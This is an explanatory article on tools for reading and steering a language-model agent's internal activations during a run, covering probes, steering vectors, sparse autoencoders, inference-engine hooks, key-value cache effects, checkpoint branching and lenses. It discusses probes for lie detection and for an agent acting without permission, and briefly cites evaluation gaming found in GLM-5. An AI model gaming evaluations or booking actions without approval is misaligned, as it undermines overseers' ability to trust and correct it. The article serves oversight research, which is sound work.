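# Interactive tools for inspecting and changing a language model's internal activations during a run

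## What happens inside a language-model agent during a run

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. It becomes an agent, a system that can work through a task in many steps, when it is connected to tools such as a calendar or a web browser and called again after every action. During a run, the model computes a huge number of intermediate values that never appear in its text. Researchers have built dashboards and notebooks that display some of these values, and a few that let a user change them and see what the agent does next.

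For example, a user might ask an agent to find half an hour this week when Ana and Ben are both free, and to book a meeting. In step one, the model writes that it needs Ana's calendar, calls a tool that fetches it, and receives her free hours. In step two, it does the same for Ben. In step three, it compares the two lists, picks Tuesday at 11:00, and calls the booking tool, which returns a confirmation. In step four, it writes a closing message to the user, and the loop stops because that message contains no tool call.

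A run, also called a trajectory, is everything from the user's request to the closing message. Each step is one cycle in which the model writes text, takes an action and gets a result. The transcript is the full text record of the run, including the instructions, the model's written reasoning, its actions and the results.

A program called the harness keeps this going. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent of this type as a model plus a harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent, which sends the model a prompt, runs any tool the model calls, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The prompt at step four therefore contains everything from steps one to three. The harness works with text throughout, usually through an interface that hides the model's internals,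 so anyone who uses a model that way gets a transcript but no activations.

A transcript is good evidence of what the agent wrote and did, but weaker evidence of the result. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. A flight-booking agent can end by announcing a booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the example of Ana and Ben, the outcome is whether there is a meeting on Tuesday. Activations are a third kind of record. They provide evidence about how the model arrived at its closing message but, like the transcript, can't settle whether the meeting exists.

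### From text to activations and back

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each one with an integer that identifies it in a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token. Its layers, often several dozen, then revise those lists one after another. The list for one token at one layer is an activation.

The layers revise by adding. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the rule for layer ℓ of a transformer, the standard design for language models, as

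$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the layer's input, and $h'_\ell$ is that input plus the output of attention. (The formula omits a rescaling step.) Attention brings in information from other tokens, while the MLP, a small network inside the layer, processes each token separately. The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Layer 5's output is still part of that total at layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it. This is a large part of why people look for meaning in the residual stream.

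After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For example, if it has written the booking call at step three as far as "Tuesday 11:", it might give "00" a probability of 0.90 and "30" a probability of 0.07, with the remaining 0.03 spread over thousands of other tokens. Software draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes probabilities for the next token. The agent writes all its text this way, including tool calls.

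Because the software samples tokens at random, two runs of the same task can differ even if nobody intervenes. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. If someone changes an activation in one run and this agent fails, they learn very little about the change's effect, because the agent fails in about a quarter of runs without any change.

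In these models, an attention mask blocks each token from drawing on later ones (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). The activations for the user's request therefore do not change as the run goes on, so a reading from step one still holds at step four, and serving software can store earlier results in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. However, when the prompt nears the model's length limit in a long run, the harness that Bolin describes replaces it with a shorter substitute. The model then computes on different tokens from those in the full transcript, and a dashboard that lines up activations with the original text would match them incorrectly.

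A fairly small open model might have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, which is about 131,000 numbers per token and 262 million for a run of 2,000 tokens. That is too many for a person to read, so every tool relies on readouts, methods that turn activations into something a person can understand. At step three of the booking task, a dashboard could show the probabilities for the next token, including likely alternatives that the transcript leaves out. It could also show the words most strongly associated with a mid-layer activation (using a readout called a lens), a score for some property of interest, or a list of labelled features.

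### Probes and projection scores

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. To build one for "about to call a tool", a researcher would collect activations from many runs, label each activation by whether a tool call followed, and train the classifier on those examples without changing the model. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

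A probe's high accuracy shows that the property can be recovered from the activations, but not whether the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues summarize this as "Decodability is not causality". Barez and colleagues list three ways a probe can mislead. It may pick up something that merely tends to accompany the property, the later layers may never use the information, and a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise. One check for the last problem is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and compare the accuracies. If the gap is small, the original accuracy is little evidence about the model. Testing whether the later layers use the information requires intervening on the activations.

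A simpler readout needs only a direction. Call the activation *a* and the direction *v*, both lists of numbers of the same length. The direction may be the weights of a linear probe, or the average activation on prompts that show some behaviour minus the average on prompts that don't. The projection score is

$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}$$

where $a \cdot v$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing, and $\|v\|^2$ is the same operation applied to *v* and itself. With two numbers in place of 4,096, let *a* = (2, 1) and *v* = (1, 1). Then $a \cdot v$ = 2 + 1 = 3 and $\|v\|^2$ = 1 + 1 = 2, so *s* = 1.5. The activation contains one and a half copies of *v*, namely (1.5, 1.5), plus a remainder of (0.5, −0.5) that has nothing to do with *v*.

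Conventions for computing the score differ, which can confuse anyone comparing two tools. For a direction associated with refusing requests, Barez and colleagues use $a \cdot v$ without dividing, which would turn the 1.5 above into a 3. To interpret either number, the user needs to know what scores are typical for that direction at that layer.

### Steering

Steering means changing activations while the model computes. The usual way is to add a multiple of a direction:

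$$a' = a + \alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α reverses its direction. With α = 2, the activation (2, 1) becomes (2, 1) + (2, 2) = (4, 3). Its score is now (4 + 3) / 2 = 3.5, and the remainder is still (0.5, −0.5).

The formula doesn't specify which layers or tokens to change, or how long *v* should be. *Steering Awareness* (2025), a study of whether models can detect such changes, adds its vectors at a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and only at the last token of the prompt. It also keeps each vector at the length computed from the data, so the same α makes a bigger change when the vector is longer. If *v* had been (2, 2), which points in the same direction as (1, 1), an α of 2 would have moved the activation to (6, 5). An agent run adds the choice of which steps to steer.

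A fixed α also shifts every activation by the same amount, even those that need no shift. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares this with a method that moves activations to a target score, but only if they fall short of a boundary. With a target of 3.5, the method adds 2*v* to an activation that scores 1.5. It adds 0.5*v* to one that scores 3, or nothing if that activation is already past the boundary.

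In the worked example the score rose from 1.5 to 3.5, by exactly α. This was no accident:

$$\frac{(a + \alpha v) \cdot v}{\|v\|^2} = s + \alpha$$

The equation holds for any *v* other than a list of zeros, including one filled with random numbers. So a score that rises after steering confirms only that the software added the vector, not that the agent's behaviour will change. A reading from a later layer is somewhat better evidence, since the layers in between could have cancelled the change, but it still measures activations rather than behaviour. Suppose *v* came from comparing prompts where an agent asks for permission with prompts where it goes ahead without asking. Steering at step three might raise the probability of asking from 0.05 to 0.20, but the agent would still book the meeting without asking in most runs.

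Researchers therefore measure detection and steering separately. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) uses the same vector to score activations and to steer, and evaluates both how well it detects a concept and how it affects the model's output.

Barez and colleagues report that steering reliably changes refusal, helpfulness and style, and they count a consistent change in behaviour as evidence that the direction has a causal role. They also call steering brittle, because a direction that works for one model or task may not work for another, and adding it can disturb several features at once. Zhang and colleagues attribute such side effects to directions that overlap with those of other concepts. When choosing the steering strength α, researchers also have to weigh the intended effect of a larger value against the damage it does to the rest of the output.

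### Features and their labels

Unlike probes and contrasting prompts, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require someone to decide beforehand what to look for. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of directions, under a penalty that keeps only a few of them active at a time. Each direction is called a feature, and the amount of it in a given activation is the feature's strength. Zhang and colleagues give a typical size of 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation has numbers, while Barez and colleagues list factors between 2 and 16.

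Training gives features index numbers but no names. To label a feature, an automated pipeline gathers the passages on which it is most active and infers what they have in common. Another method applies the model's output matrix to the feature's direction to see which words it promotes, so a feature that promotes "Food" and "food" is labelled the food feature. Either way, the label is a guess from examples. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly, requiring it to influence the behaviour it stands for, and they caution that many features from sparse autoencoders may have no such influence. If a dashboard shows "scheduling conflict" as active at step three, the passages behind the label are worth reading before concluding anything about Ana and Ben.

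### When a tool can act

A tool can work on a recording after the run. The user can spend an hour on a single token, go back, and try another readout. But by then the agent has taken its actions, such as putting a meeting on the calendar.

A tool can read the model's activations during the run without changing them. It shows scores while the agent is working, so a user who sees something odd at step two can stop the run before the booking call at step three. But the user has only seconds to interpret each score before the next action.

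The tool can also let the user change something during the run. The user can steer the model by changing its internal activations, or make a message intervention by inserting or editing text without changing the activations directly. For example, the user might add "check with Ben before booking" after step two. Both methods can prevent a bad action, but they make the rest of the run harder to interpret because everything after the change is partly a result of what the user did.

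Most of what researchers know about language models' internals comes from settings simpler than an agent's run. Barez and colleagues observe that most methods for tracing a model's computation explain a single token, and that behaviour spread over many tokens is still hard to summarise. Van Duijn and colleagues review the evidence on capacities such as self-knowledge and planning with a model of the world. They find many behavioural tests, but almost no evidence for agents on what the activations encode or whether the model uses that information.

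Because so little is settled, people disagree about what a tool for agent runs should let users do. Some think it should only show the run. Others think users must be able to manually change what they see to find out whether it matters. A third group would have software do both the monitoring and the intervening, because it can keep up with an agent when a person can't. A fourth thinks that reading transcripts and inserting messages is enough, and that working with activations isn't worth the effort.

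These views differ on whether internal readings provide information that the transcript doesn't, whether changing an activation makes the agent act as intended, and whether people with these tools judge and decide better than people without them.

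## How software reads and changes activations while a model is serving requests

Any tool that shows or changes activations needs software that can access them partway through the model's computation. The standard mechanism is the hook, a point in the model's code where other code can copy or alter an activation. For an agent, the software also has to be fast, because a long run involves many calls to the model and someone may be waiting on each one.

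### What happens at a hook

TransformerLens is an open-source library for research on the internals of language models. It adds small named modules to a model that normally return their input unchanged. For example, TransformerLens' *The Hook System* uses the name `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` for the residual stream after block 5. To steer the model at that point, a user writes a short function that takes an activation and returns it with α*v* added, then attaches the function to that name. When the model runs, blocks 0 to 5 compute as usual. The module passes their result to the user's function, and block 6 receives whatever the function returns. The original values are not used again unless the function saved a copy.

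If a hook function returns nothing, the activations continue unchanged, so a hook can also read activations without changing them. A hook can also replace an activation with one from a different prompt, which is a common way to test what that activation contributes. If a user attaches a hook that changes activations by hand and forgets to remove it, it will affect the next run as well.

With nnsight, another research library, the user writes ordinary Python instead of hooks to read or assign a layer's output, and the library runs that code when the model reaches the layer. It works with any model written in PyTorch, the framework behind most open models. TransformerLens used to be more restrictive because its developers had to reimplement every model family inside the library, and any difference from the original could be a bug. It now wraps the original code from Hugging Face, the main public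 source of open models, and supports 48 architectures, according to *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026).

### Why these libraries are slow for long runs

TransformerLens and the standard version of nnsight run on Hugging Face Transformers, a general-purpose library of model code. Companies that serve a model to many users run an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, which handles far more requests on the same hardware.

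Part of the gain comes from batching, in which the engine merges tokens from many users' requests into one pass through the model and adds new requests as they arrive. Another part comes from reducing the overhead of issuing instructions to the GPU, the chip that does the arithmetic. At startup, vLLM does trial runs and records the whole sequence of GPU operations as a "CUDA graph". It later replays this recording, so Python code doesn't have to launch each operation separately.

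A model processes the prompt in one go (prefill), then generates new tokens one at a time (decode). Hook overhead matters most during decode. If an agent writes 10,000 tokens and a tool has one hook at each of 32 layers, the hooks fire 320,000 times in this phase. An ordinary Python hook can make the GPU wait for the CPU each time, and it prevents the engine from replaying its recorded GPU operations.

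In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that seven hooks per layer on Hugging Face Transformers added 34% to 60% overhead with plain PyTorch hooks and 54% to 71% with nnsight. This is in addition to the slower speed of Transformers itself. Hooks can slow a fast engine even more. At one request per second, an early version of vLLM Hook, a plug-in from IBM, raised the median wait for the first token from 12–34 milliseconds to 152–252.

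Their library, DMI-Lib, added 0.4% to 6.8% in the seven-hook test. Its hooks copy activations into a reserved area of GPU memory, and a separate process moves them out while the model keeps computing. IBM's plug-in has since improved. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a November version that includes the copying or steering operation in the recorded graph, and they report only a small slowdown in decoding.

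Reading activations can slightly change a run even without steering. A hook can stop the engine from fusing two operations, which changes how it rounds the intermediate values. In tests by Yu and colleagues, hooks on the residual stream left the output identical to the last bit, but hooks on some values inside attention changed it slightly when the model used 16-bit numbers. The differences are small, but a small change in a probability occasionally changes which token the software samples.

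### How vLLM-Lens finds one user's tokens in a shared batch

Alan Cooney's open-source plug-in *vLLM-Lens*, released in April 2026, lets vLLM users read and steer activations. A user sends an ordinary request with extra fields. One field lists the layers whose residual stream the plug-in should return, and another contains steering vectors. According to the documentation, each vector comes with the layers and token positions to change and a scale, the α in the steering formula. The plug-in intercepts the request, installs hooks if they aren't already there, and sends the vectors to the processes that control the GPUs.

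The difficult part is handling a batch shared by several requests. Suppose one user has just sent a prompt of five tokens, a second user's agent is writing its next token, and a third user has sent a prompt of three tokens. vLLM lays these nine tokens end to end, one row per token, and runs them through the model together. It also keeps a list of the boundaries between requests, here 0, 5, 6 and 9, and a list of which request occupies each stretch. If the second user asked for steering, the plug-in looks up her request, finds that it starts at row 5 and ends before row 6, and adds the vector to that row only.

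A large model may be spread over several GPUs. When each GPU computes a share of every layer, the GPUs add up their results, so each has the same residual stream. The plug-in can therefore read from just one GPU, but it steers on all of them because changing only one copy would make the copies inconsistent.

The plug-in moves the activations into ordinary memory and compresses them without loss. When the model finishes generating, the plug-in removes the activations for any extra tokens that vLLM computed and attaches the rest to the response. This timing is convenient for an agent because each step begins with one call to the model. The harness receives the text of a tool call together with the activations that produced it, so it can compute a probe score before running the tool. But a dashboard that relied on this response couldn't update token by token, and the user has to choose the steering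 before the step begins.

To measure speed, the developers generated 1,000 completions with OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, and extracted one layer's residual stream for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face Transformers, 10.6 times faster than the vLLM version of nnsight, and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM running without extraction.

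The developers note that they ran every tool on the cluster on which they had optimised their own, which may have favoured it. They also left out nnsight's remote service. But they expect their tool to have a bigger advantage in realistic audits, where different requests in a batch need different operations. The comparison with nnsight is probably the most outdated. They tested version 0.6.3, and in a provisional test of a newer version nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. By late November 2026 nnsight had reached version 0.8.4. The benchmark also measured how quickly a tool completes a thousand short jobs, not how long one person waits for a single agent's next step.

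In a second test, which covered larger models, the developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples, using machines with four H100 GPUs each. Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, took 4 minutes 26 seconds on four machines. GLM-5, with 745 billion, took 5 minutes 43 seconds on five, and Gemma 3 27B took just under two minutes on part of one machine. The developers could not compare these timings with other tools because nnsight's vLLM version ran out of memory. The timings show that probing a trillion-parameter model is practical with sixteen such GPUs. Probing models of this size matters because some behaviour may appear only at this scale. The developers cite work that found evaluation gaming in GLM-5 but not in smaller models.

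vLLM-Lens reads and changes only the residual stream, which is its main limitation. To get the output of a particular attention head, for example, a user has to edit the source code or choose a more flexible library.

### interp-engine and Goodfire's work on Kimi K2 Thinking

interp-engine gives access to more of the model. It is the software behind Neuronpedia, a website where people can look up features and steer open models. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, describes 34 hook points that keep the same names across model families, so a researcher can compare the same location in two models without writing special code for each. It runs on vLLM by default. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, Lin reports over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face Transformers, and a generation about seven times faster in a side-by-side demonstration of one lens. Both figures use the slow library as the baseline,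 so they don't tell a user how much speed she gives up compared with plain vLLM.

Lin also reports checking more than 50 models against other engines and finding incorrect outputs in some of them. Someone building a dashboard could easily miss such errors, because a wrong activation looks like any other list of numbers.

Fixed hook points also limit which values can be read. Anyone who needs a value from elsewhere would have to extend the engine, and some values never exist in a form that a hook can copy. For example, fast engines usually compute attention in a single fused operation that doesn't write out how strongly each token attends to each earlier one. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, a comparison by the group behind DMI-Lib, notes that neither DMI-Lib nor vLLM's built-in extraction can capture these attention patterns without changing the operation itself. The plug-in that Ko and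 colleagues describe saves the inputs to attention for selected heads and recomputes their patterns afterwards.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes a different approach to a trillion-parameter model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Goodfire, an interpretability company, needed one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens to train a sparse autoencoder. It modified SGLang to save the residual stream after a layer's MLP, where the GPUs have already combined their results. Its engineers faced the same bookkeeping problem as vLLM-Lens, but SGLang also splits long prompts into chunks, so one document's activations arrive in several pieces. They reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines could do the whole job in six hours, compared with close to a week for a simpler method.

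The recording system that Goodfire describes saves activations only from the residual stream and only during prefill, so it can't record a model as it generates text. To keep the system simple, the engineers generated the model's text in advance and fed it back as a prompt. They also left out support for CUDA graphs, which mainly speed up decode.

Goodfire then trained its autoencoder and built steering on top of the same server. Users of its demonstration can turn features up or down in the middle of the model's written reasoning, which gives finer control than choosing a vector before each step. The company doesn't explain how the steering works or give figures for how reliably it has the intended effect.

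### How much there is to store

The memory needed for one layer is the number of tokens times the numbers per activation times the bytes per number. Take a run of 100,000 tokens, an activation of 4,096 numbers, and two bytes for each:

$$100{,}000 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \approx 819 \text{ million bytes}$$

That is about 0.8 gigabytes, or 26 gigabytes for all 32 layers. Schmitt-Ulms's *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* gives 268 megabytes for four layers and 8,000 tokens of a model of this width, which is the same amount per token per layer. Larger models need more space because their activations are wider. Goodfire's 3 billion tokens took up about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 kilobytes each, so a run of 100,000 tokens would need about 1.1 gigabytes.

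These estimates assume that the tool saves each token's activations once. In a run of 100 steps that each add 1,000 tokens, a tool that saved the whole prompt's activations again at every step would save about 5 million activations per layer instead of 100,000, and these would take up 41 gigabytes.

A tool could save only a probe's score for each token, which would take 200 kilobytes for the whole run at two bytes a score. But then nobody could later try a different probe or look for something they hadn't thought of at the time.

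Moving the data can be a bigger problem than storing it, because the link between the GPU and ordinary memory has limited capacity. In a prefill-only test, Yu and colleagues found that a small set of hooks added 13% to 32% overhead, while all 325 hooks added 575% to 726%. When the link is full, DMI-Lib can either slow the model down or stop recording some requests. If it stops recording them, a dashboard may have no readings for the step a user wants to see.

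If nobody steered the run, the user can save storage by keeping only the text and computing the activations later. The user sends the transcript back as one long prompt and reads the activations during prefill, much as Goodfire did. vLLM's built-in extraction suits this method because it saves activations only for prompt tokens. The method requires exactly the tokens that the model originally processed, including any shortened prompts. If someone steered the run, replaying the text alone gives different activations from the ones that produced the agent's actions.

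### Why switching steering off doesn't restore the run

Steering an activation affects later tokens as well as the next one. For every token, each layer stores keys and values in the key-value cache, which later tokens use in attention. If software changes an activation at layer 20, the layers above it compute and store keys and values based on the changed activation.

The booking agent has written "I will" and would normally continue with "ask". A user steers at the token "will", the agent writes "book" instead, and the user switches steering off. In a toy model of this example, each token's cache entry is a single number, and the model chooses the next word from the average of the entries so far. Without steering, the entries for "I", "will" and "ask" are 1, 2 and 3. Steering raises the entry for "will" from 2 to 6, and the entry for "book" is 9.

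| What the user does | "I" | "will" | Third token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never steers | 1 | 2 | "ask", 3 | 2 |
| Steers at "will", then stops | 1 | 6 | "book", 9 | 5.33 |
| Also recomputes the cache | 1 | 2 | "book", 9 | 4 |
| Also deletes "book" and lets the model write again | 1 | 2 | "ask", 3 | 2 |

In the second row, steering is already off when the model generates the fourth word, but the average is 5.33 instead of 2. Recomputing the cache corrects the entry for "will" but leaves "book" in the text. Restoring the original run also requires deleting "book" and having the software sample "ask" again. The entry for "I" never changes because it comes before the steered token.

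The problem is worse in a real model, which has many layers. The upper layers computed their entries for "book" while attending to the altered entries for "will", so repairing only the steered token's entries would leave errors in the entries for later tokens. The software has to recompute all entries from the first steered token onwards.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the cache separately from that of the text. They fixed the wording of a first exchange with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, and added a vector for a concept such as "love" while the model computed the cache for that exchange. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether someone had injected a concept. The probability of "yes" was 39.9%, compared with 0.8% without an injection. The text was identical in both cases, so the difference must have come from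 the cache. The effect depended heavily on the prompt, which included a document explaining how a model might detect an injection. Without that document, the probability rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. A user who asks a question or two after steering and sees nothing odd therefore can't conclude that the cache is unaffected.

Some researchers use this persistence on purpose. The method in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes the cache once, after the model has processed the prompt, and that change affects later tokens. The effect of ordinary steering can instead build up, because every token the model processes with steering on adds another altered entry to the cache.

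The engine determines whether altered entries carry over to the agent's next step. If it recomputes the whole prompt, the altered entries are lost and only the text remains. Many engines save time by reusing stored entries for text they have already processed. An engine that looks up entries by their text alone would reuse the altered ones, so a steering tool has to keep them separate or discard them.

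### Recomputing the cache and branching

Recomputing takes fairly little compute, because the model can process existing text in a single pass. At the rate Goodfire reports for its eight GPUs, 100,000 tokens would take about seven seconds, though that rate comes from a server working on many documents at once. Recomputing is enough if the user wants to keep the text and remove only the part of the change that isn't visible in it.

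To compare the agent's behavior with and without steering, a user needs a branch, which is a second continuation from a saved step. The tool has to cut the transcript back to that step and compute a clean cache. It also has to restore the agent's environment, such as files, databases and running programs. Otherwise, changes made by the steered agent, such as booking a meeting, will still be in place when the unsteered agent starts.

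Common agent software often does only part of this. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examines 12 systems for saving and restoring agents. Several, including the widely used LangGraph, restore the conversation and the agent's progress but not the files in its workspace. When a user resumes from an earlier point, LangGraph also reruns the tool calls that came after it. In the booking example, resuming just before the booking call could add a second meeting to the calendar.

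*SPROUT* (2026), a system for training software agents, saves a copy of the file system with the matching text context after each turn. Each new copy stores only what changed during that turn. SPROUT doesn't let programs keep running in the background, so everything that matters between turns is on disk. Each branch starts in a fresh virtual machine with its own layer of changes, and several branches can share the same history without interfering with each other.

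That rule is too strict for agents that work inside a program for a long time, such as a debugger or a chip-design tool. Restarting the program for every branch would be slow. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) argues that this leads agents to explore fewer alternatives, and proposes copying the live session instead. *DeltaBox* (2026) keeps frozen copies of the agent's processes and can restore one in a few milliseconds. It makes these copies while the agent waits for the model to respond, which hides most of the copying delay.

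A sandbox can only restore what is inside it. If the agent has sent Ben an email or changed a calendar on someone else's server, restoring a checkpoint won't undo that, so experiments with branches need simulated versions of these services. A checkpoint like SPROUT's also doesn't preserve steering, because it stores text, and the engine rebuilds the cache from that text without steering. This is correct for an unsteered branch, but a user who wants to branch from the middle of a steered run has to save the altered cache too, or apply the same vectors again at the same tokens.

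### Who can use any of this

All these methods require access to the model while it computes. Anyone with enough hardware can download an open model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and install hooks. A trillion-parameter model requires a small cluster. The developer of a closed model can install hooks on its own systems, but its customers normally get only text.

NDIF's *Get Started* describes a free service for researchers that hosts large open models, including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. A researcher writes nnsight code on a laptop, and NDIF runs it on its own machines. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* (2025) presents this as a form of structured access, in which people can inspect and change a model's computation without holding the weights. A company could in principle offer its closed models in the same way.

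## The view that a tool should show the run and leave it alone

Suppose a probe for "about to act without permission" gives a high score at the start of step three of the booking task, and the agent then books the meeting without asking. If nobody interfered, both the score and the booking come from the model's normal operation. A user could collect a few hundred runs without interference and count how often a high score came before an unapproved booking. If someone steered the agent at step two, the run would be useless for that count, because the score at step three would partly reflect the steering.

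The main reason to want a tool that only reads activations is that its readings remain evidence about what the model would have done without the tool. Other people can also check a reading later, since anyone with the exact tokens of an unsteered run can recompute the activations and try a different readout. A wrong reading wastes some of the user's time but doesn't change what the agent does.

Imprecise methods also cause fewer problems when researchers only read activations than when they change them. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic requested, says this is probably true of a readout called the Jacobian lens. Removing a concept along a slightly wrong direction removes only part of it, and pushing harder to compensate also increases the error.

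The argument depends on the user not reacting to the display. In a chat, someone who sees a flattery score rise may word her next message differently, and the display has then affected the run even though the software never changed an activation. This is less of a problem when an agent works unattended. Observation also can't establish whether the model uses the information that a readout picks up, which is the main objection from people who want to intervene.

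### Lenses

The simplest lens is the logit lens. After its last layer, a model uses a matrix to score every token in the vocabulary, and the logit lens applies that same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer. This assumes that each number in the activation means the same thing at that layer as it does at the end. The assumption is reasonable in late layers but less so in earlier ones, where the logit lens often produces words that make no sense.

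Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for this. For each layer ℓ they compute

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial a_{\text{last}}(t')}{\partial a_\ell(t)}$$

The fraction measures how much the final-layer activation at token t′ would change after a tiny change to the layer-ℓ activation at token t. The average covers 1,000 prompts, all tokens t, and every t′ from t onwards. The result is one matrix per layer, which researchers compute once for each model. To read an activation *a*, software multiplies it by this matrix, rescales the result, and applies $W_U$, the matrix that the model normally uses to score words:

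$$\text{readout} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \text{rescale}(J_\ell\, a)\big)$$

Softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The user sees the highest-scoring words. If $J_\ell$ leaves every activation unchanged, the formula gives the logit lens.

For example, take an activation of two numbers, (1, 3). Suppose that in the final layer a high first number makes "conflict" more likely and a high second number makes "lunch" more likely. The logit lens would rank "lunch" first. But if the layers in between usually swap the two numbers, $J_\ell$ turns (1, 3) into (3, 1), and the Jacobian lens ranks "conflict" first.

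Including later tokens matters because a model often retrieves information well before it needs it. In the review's example of a sentence about Michael Jordan, the model has probably already retrieved "basketball" at the word "Jordan", though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word and only becomes plausible a little later. The Jacobian is averaged because, on a single prompt, it would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever that prompt happens to do with the concept.

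An older alternative, the tuned lens, uses a separately trained map for each layer to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip ahead to the answer instead of showing the steps before it.

Neuronpedia demonstrates the Jacobian lens on the question of how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model, from the open Qwen family, answers correctly without writing any reasoning, and "spiders" is the top word in the lens. In another example, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" was the top word across a range of layers, but in the last few layers the lens showed the rest of "crookedly" instead. A user who reads only those last layers would mostly see what the model is about to write, which the transcript will soon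 show.

The lens can only show concepts that have a single token. "Double booking" could at best appear as two separate words, and the user would have to notice that they belong together. The lens also gives an unstructured list, so if it shows "Ana", "Ben" and "busy" at step three, the user can't tell who is busy. In roughly the first third of the layers the readouts are mostly noise, and even in the middle layers some are hard to interpret.

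The Jacobian lens can also miss information that the model is using. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. The model supplied one, but "adjective" didn't appear in the lens unless they asked the model to name the part of speech. They suspect the lens could also miss a bad behaviour that training had made automatic. According to the review, the lens is likely to produce both misses and false positives, and should be used mainly to generate hypotheses. Results from small models may need extra caution. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the Jacobian lens recovered the model's next token less well than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested.

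Gurnee and colleagues' viewer shows the results in a table, with a column for each position in the text, a row for each layer, and the top word in each cell. A user can pin a word and see how highly it ranks in every cell. With 25 layers, a booking run of 2,000 tokens would fill 50,000 cells, so pinning is probably the only practical way to follow a whole run. A pinned word works much like a probe but requires no labelled examples.

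### Probe scores, features and sentences

Probe scores are easy to chart because there is one number per token. But a probe trained on chat messages may give unreliable scores on very different text, such as the output of a calendar tool, and the chart would not show that those scores are unreliable.

Sparse autoencoders give the user far more to look at. If 50 features are active on each token, a step of 300 tokens gives 15,000 readings, many of them about grammar or particular words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce this by averaging the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and training a sparse autoencoder on those averages. The example step would then give about 50 readings.

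Anthropic compared averaged features with per-token features on a small open model, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The judge picked out the right turn from ten candidates 74% of the time using averaged features and 95% of the time using per-token features, but it preferred the averaged features as a description of the whole turn 77% of the time. In one turn, the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest per-token features were about numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary and suggests using averaged features to decide which step to look at and per-token features to see what happened inside it.

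A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models, each starting as a copy of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The verbalizer's reward is higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original.

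To measure success, they use the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the rebuilt activation}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean}}$$

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Before the main training, the researchers train both models on summaries written by Claude, which typically brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The finished systems reach 0.6 to 0.8.

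Nothing in this training directly rewards true descriptions. The verbalizer often gets the topic right but invents the details. For a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust broad themes more than specific claims, especially when a theme recurs across neighbouring tokens. A user can check a claim about the prompt by reading the prompt, but has no such check for a claim about what the model is thinking. The verbalizer is also a language model itself, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

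Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token of a 2,000-token booking run would take about a million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for a full transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens. For most agent runs, someone has to choose which tokens to describe.

### A display for the booking run

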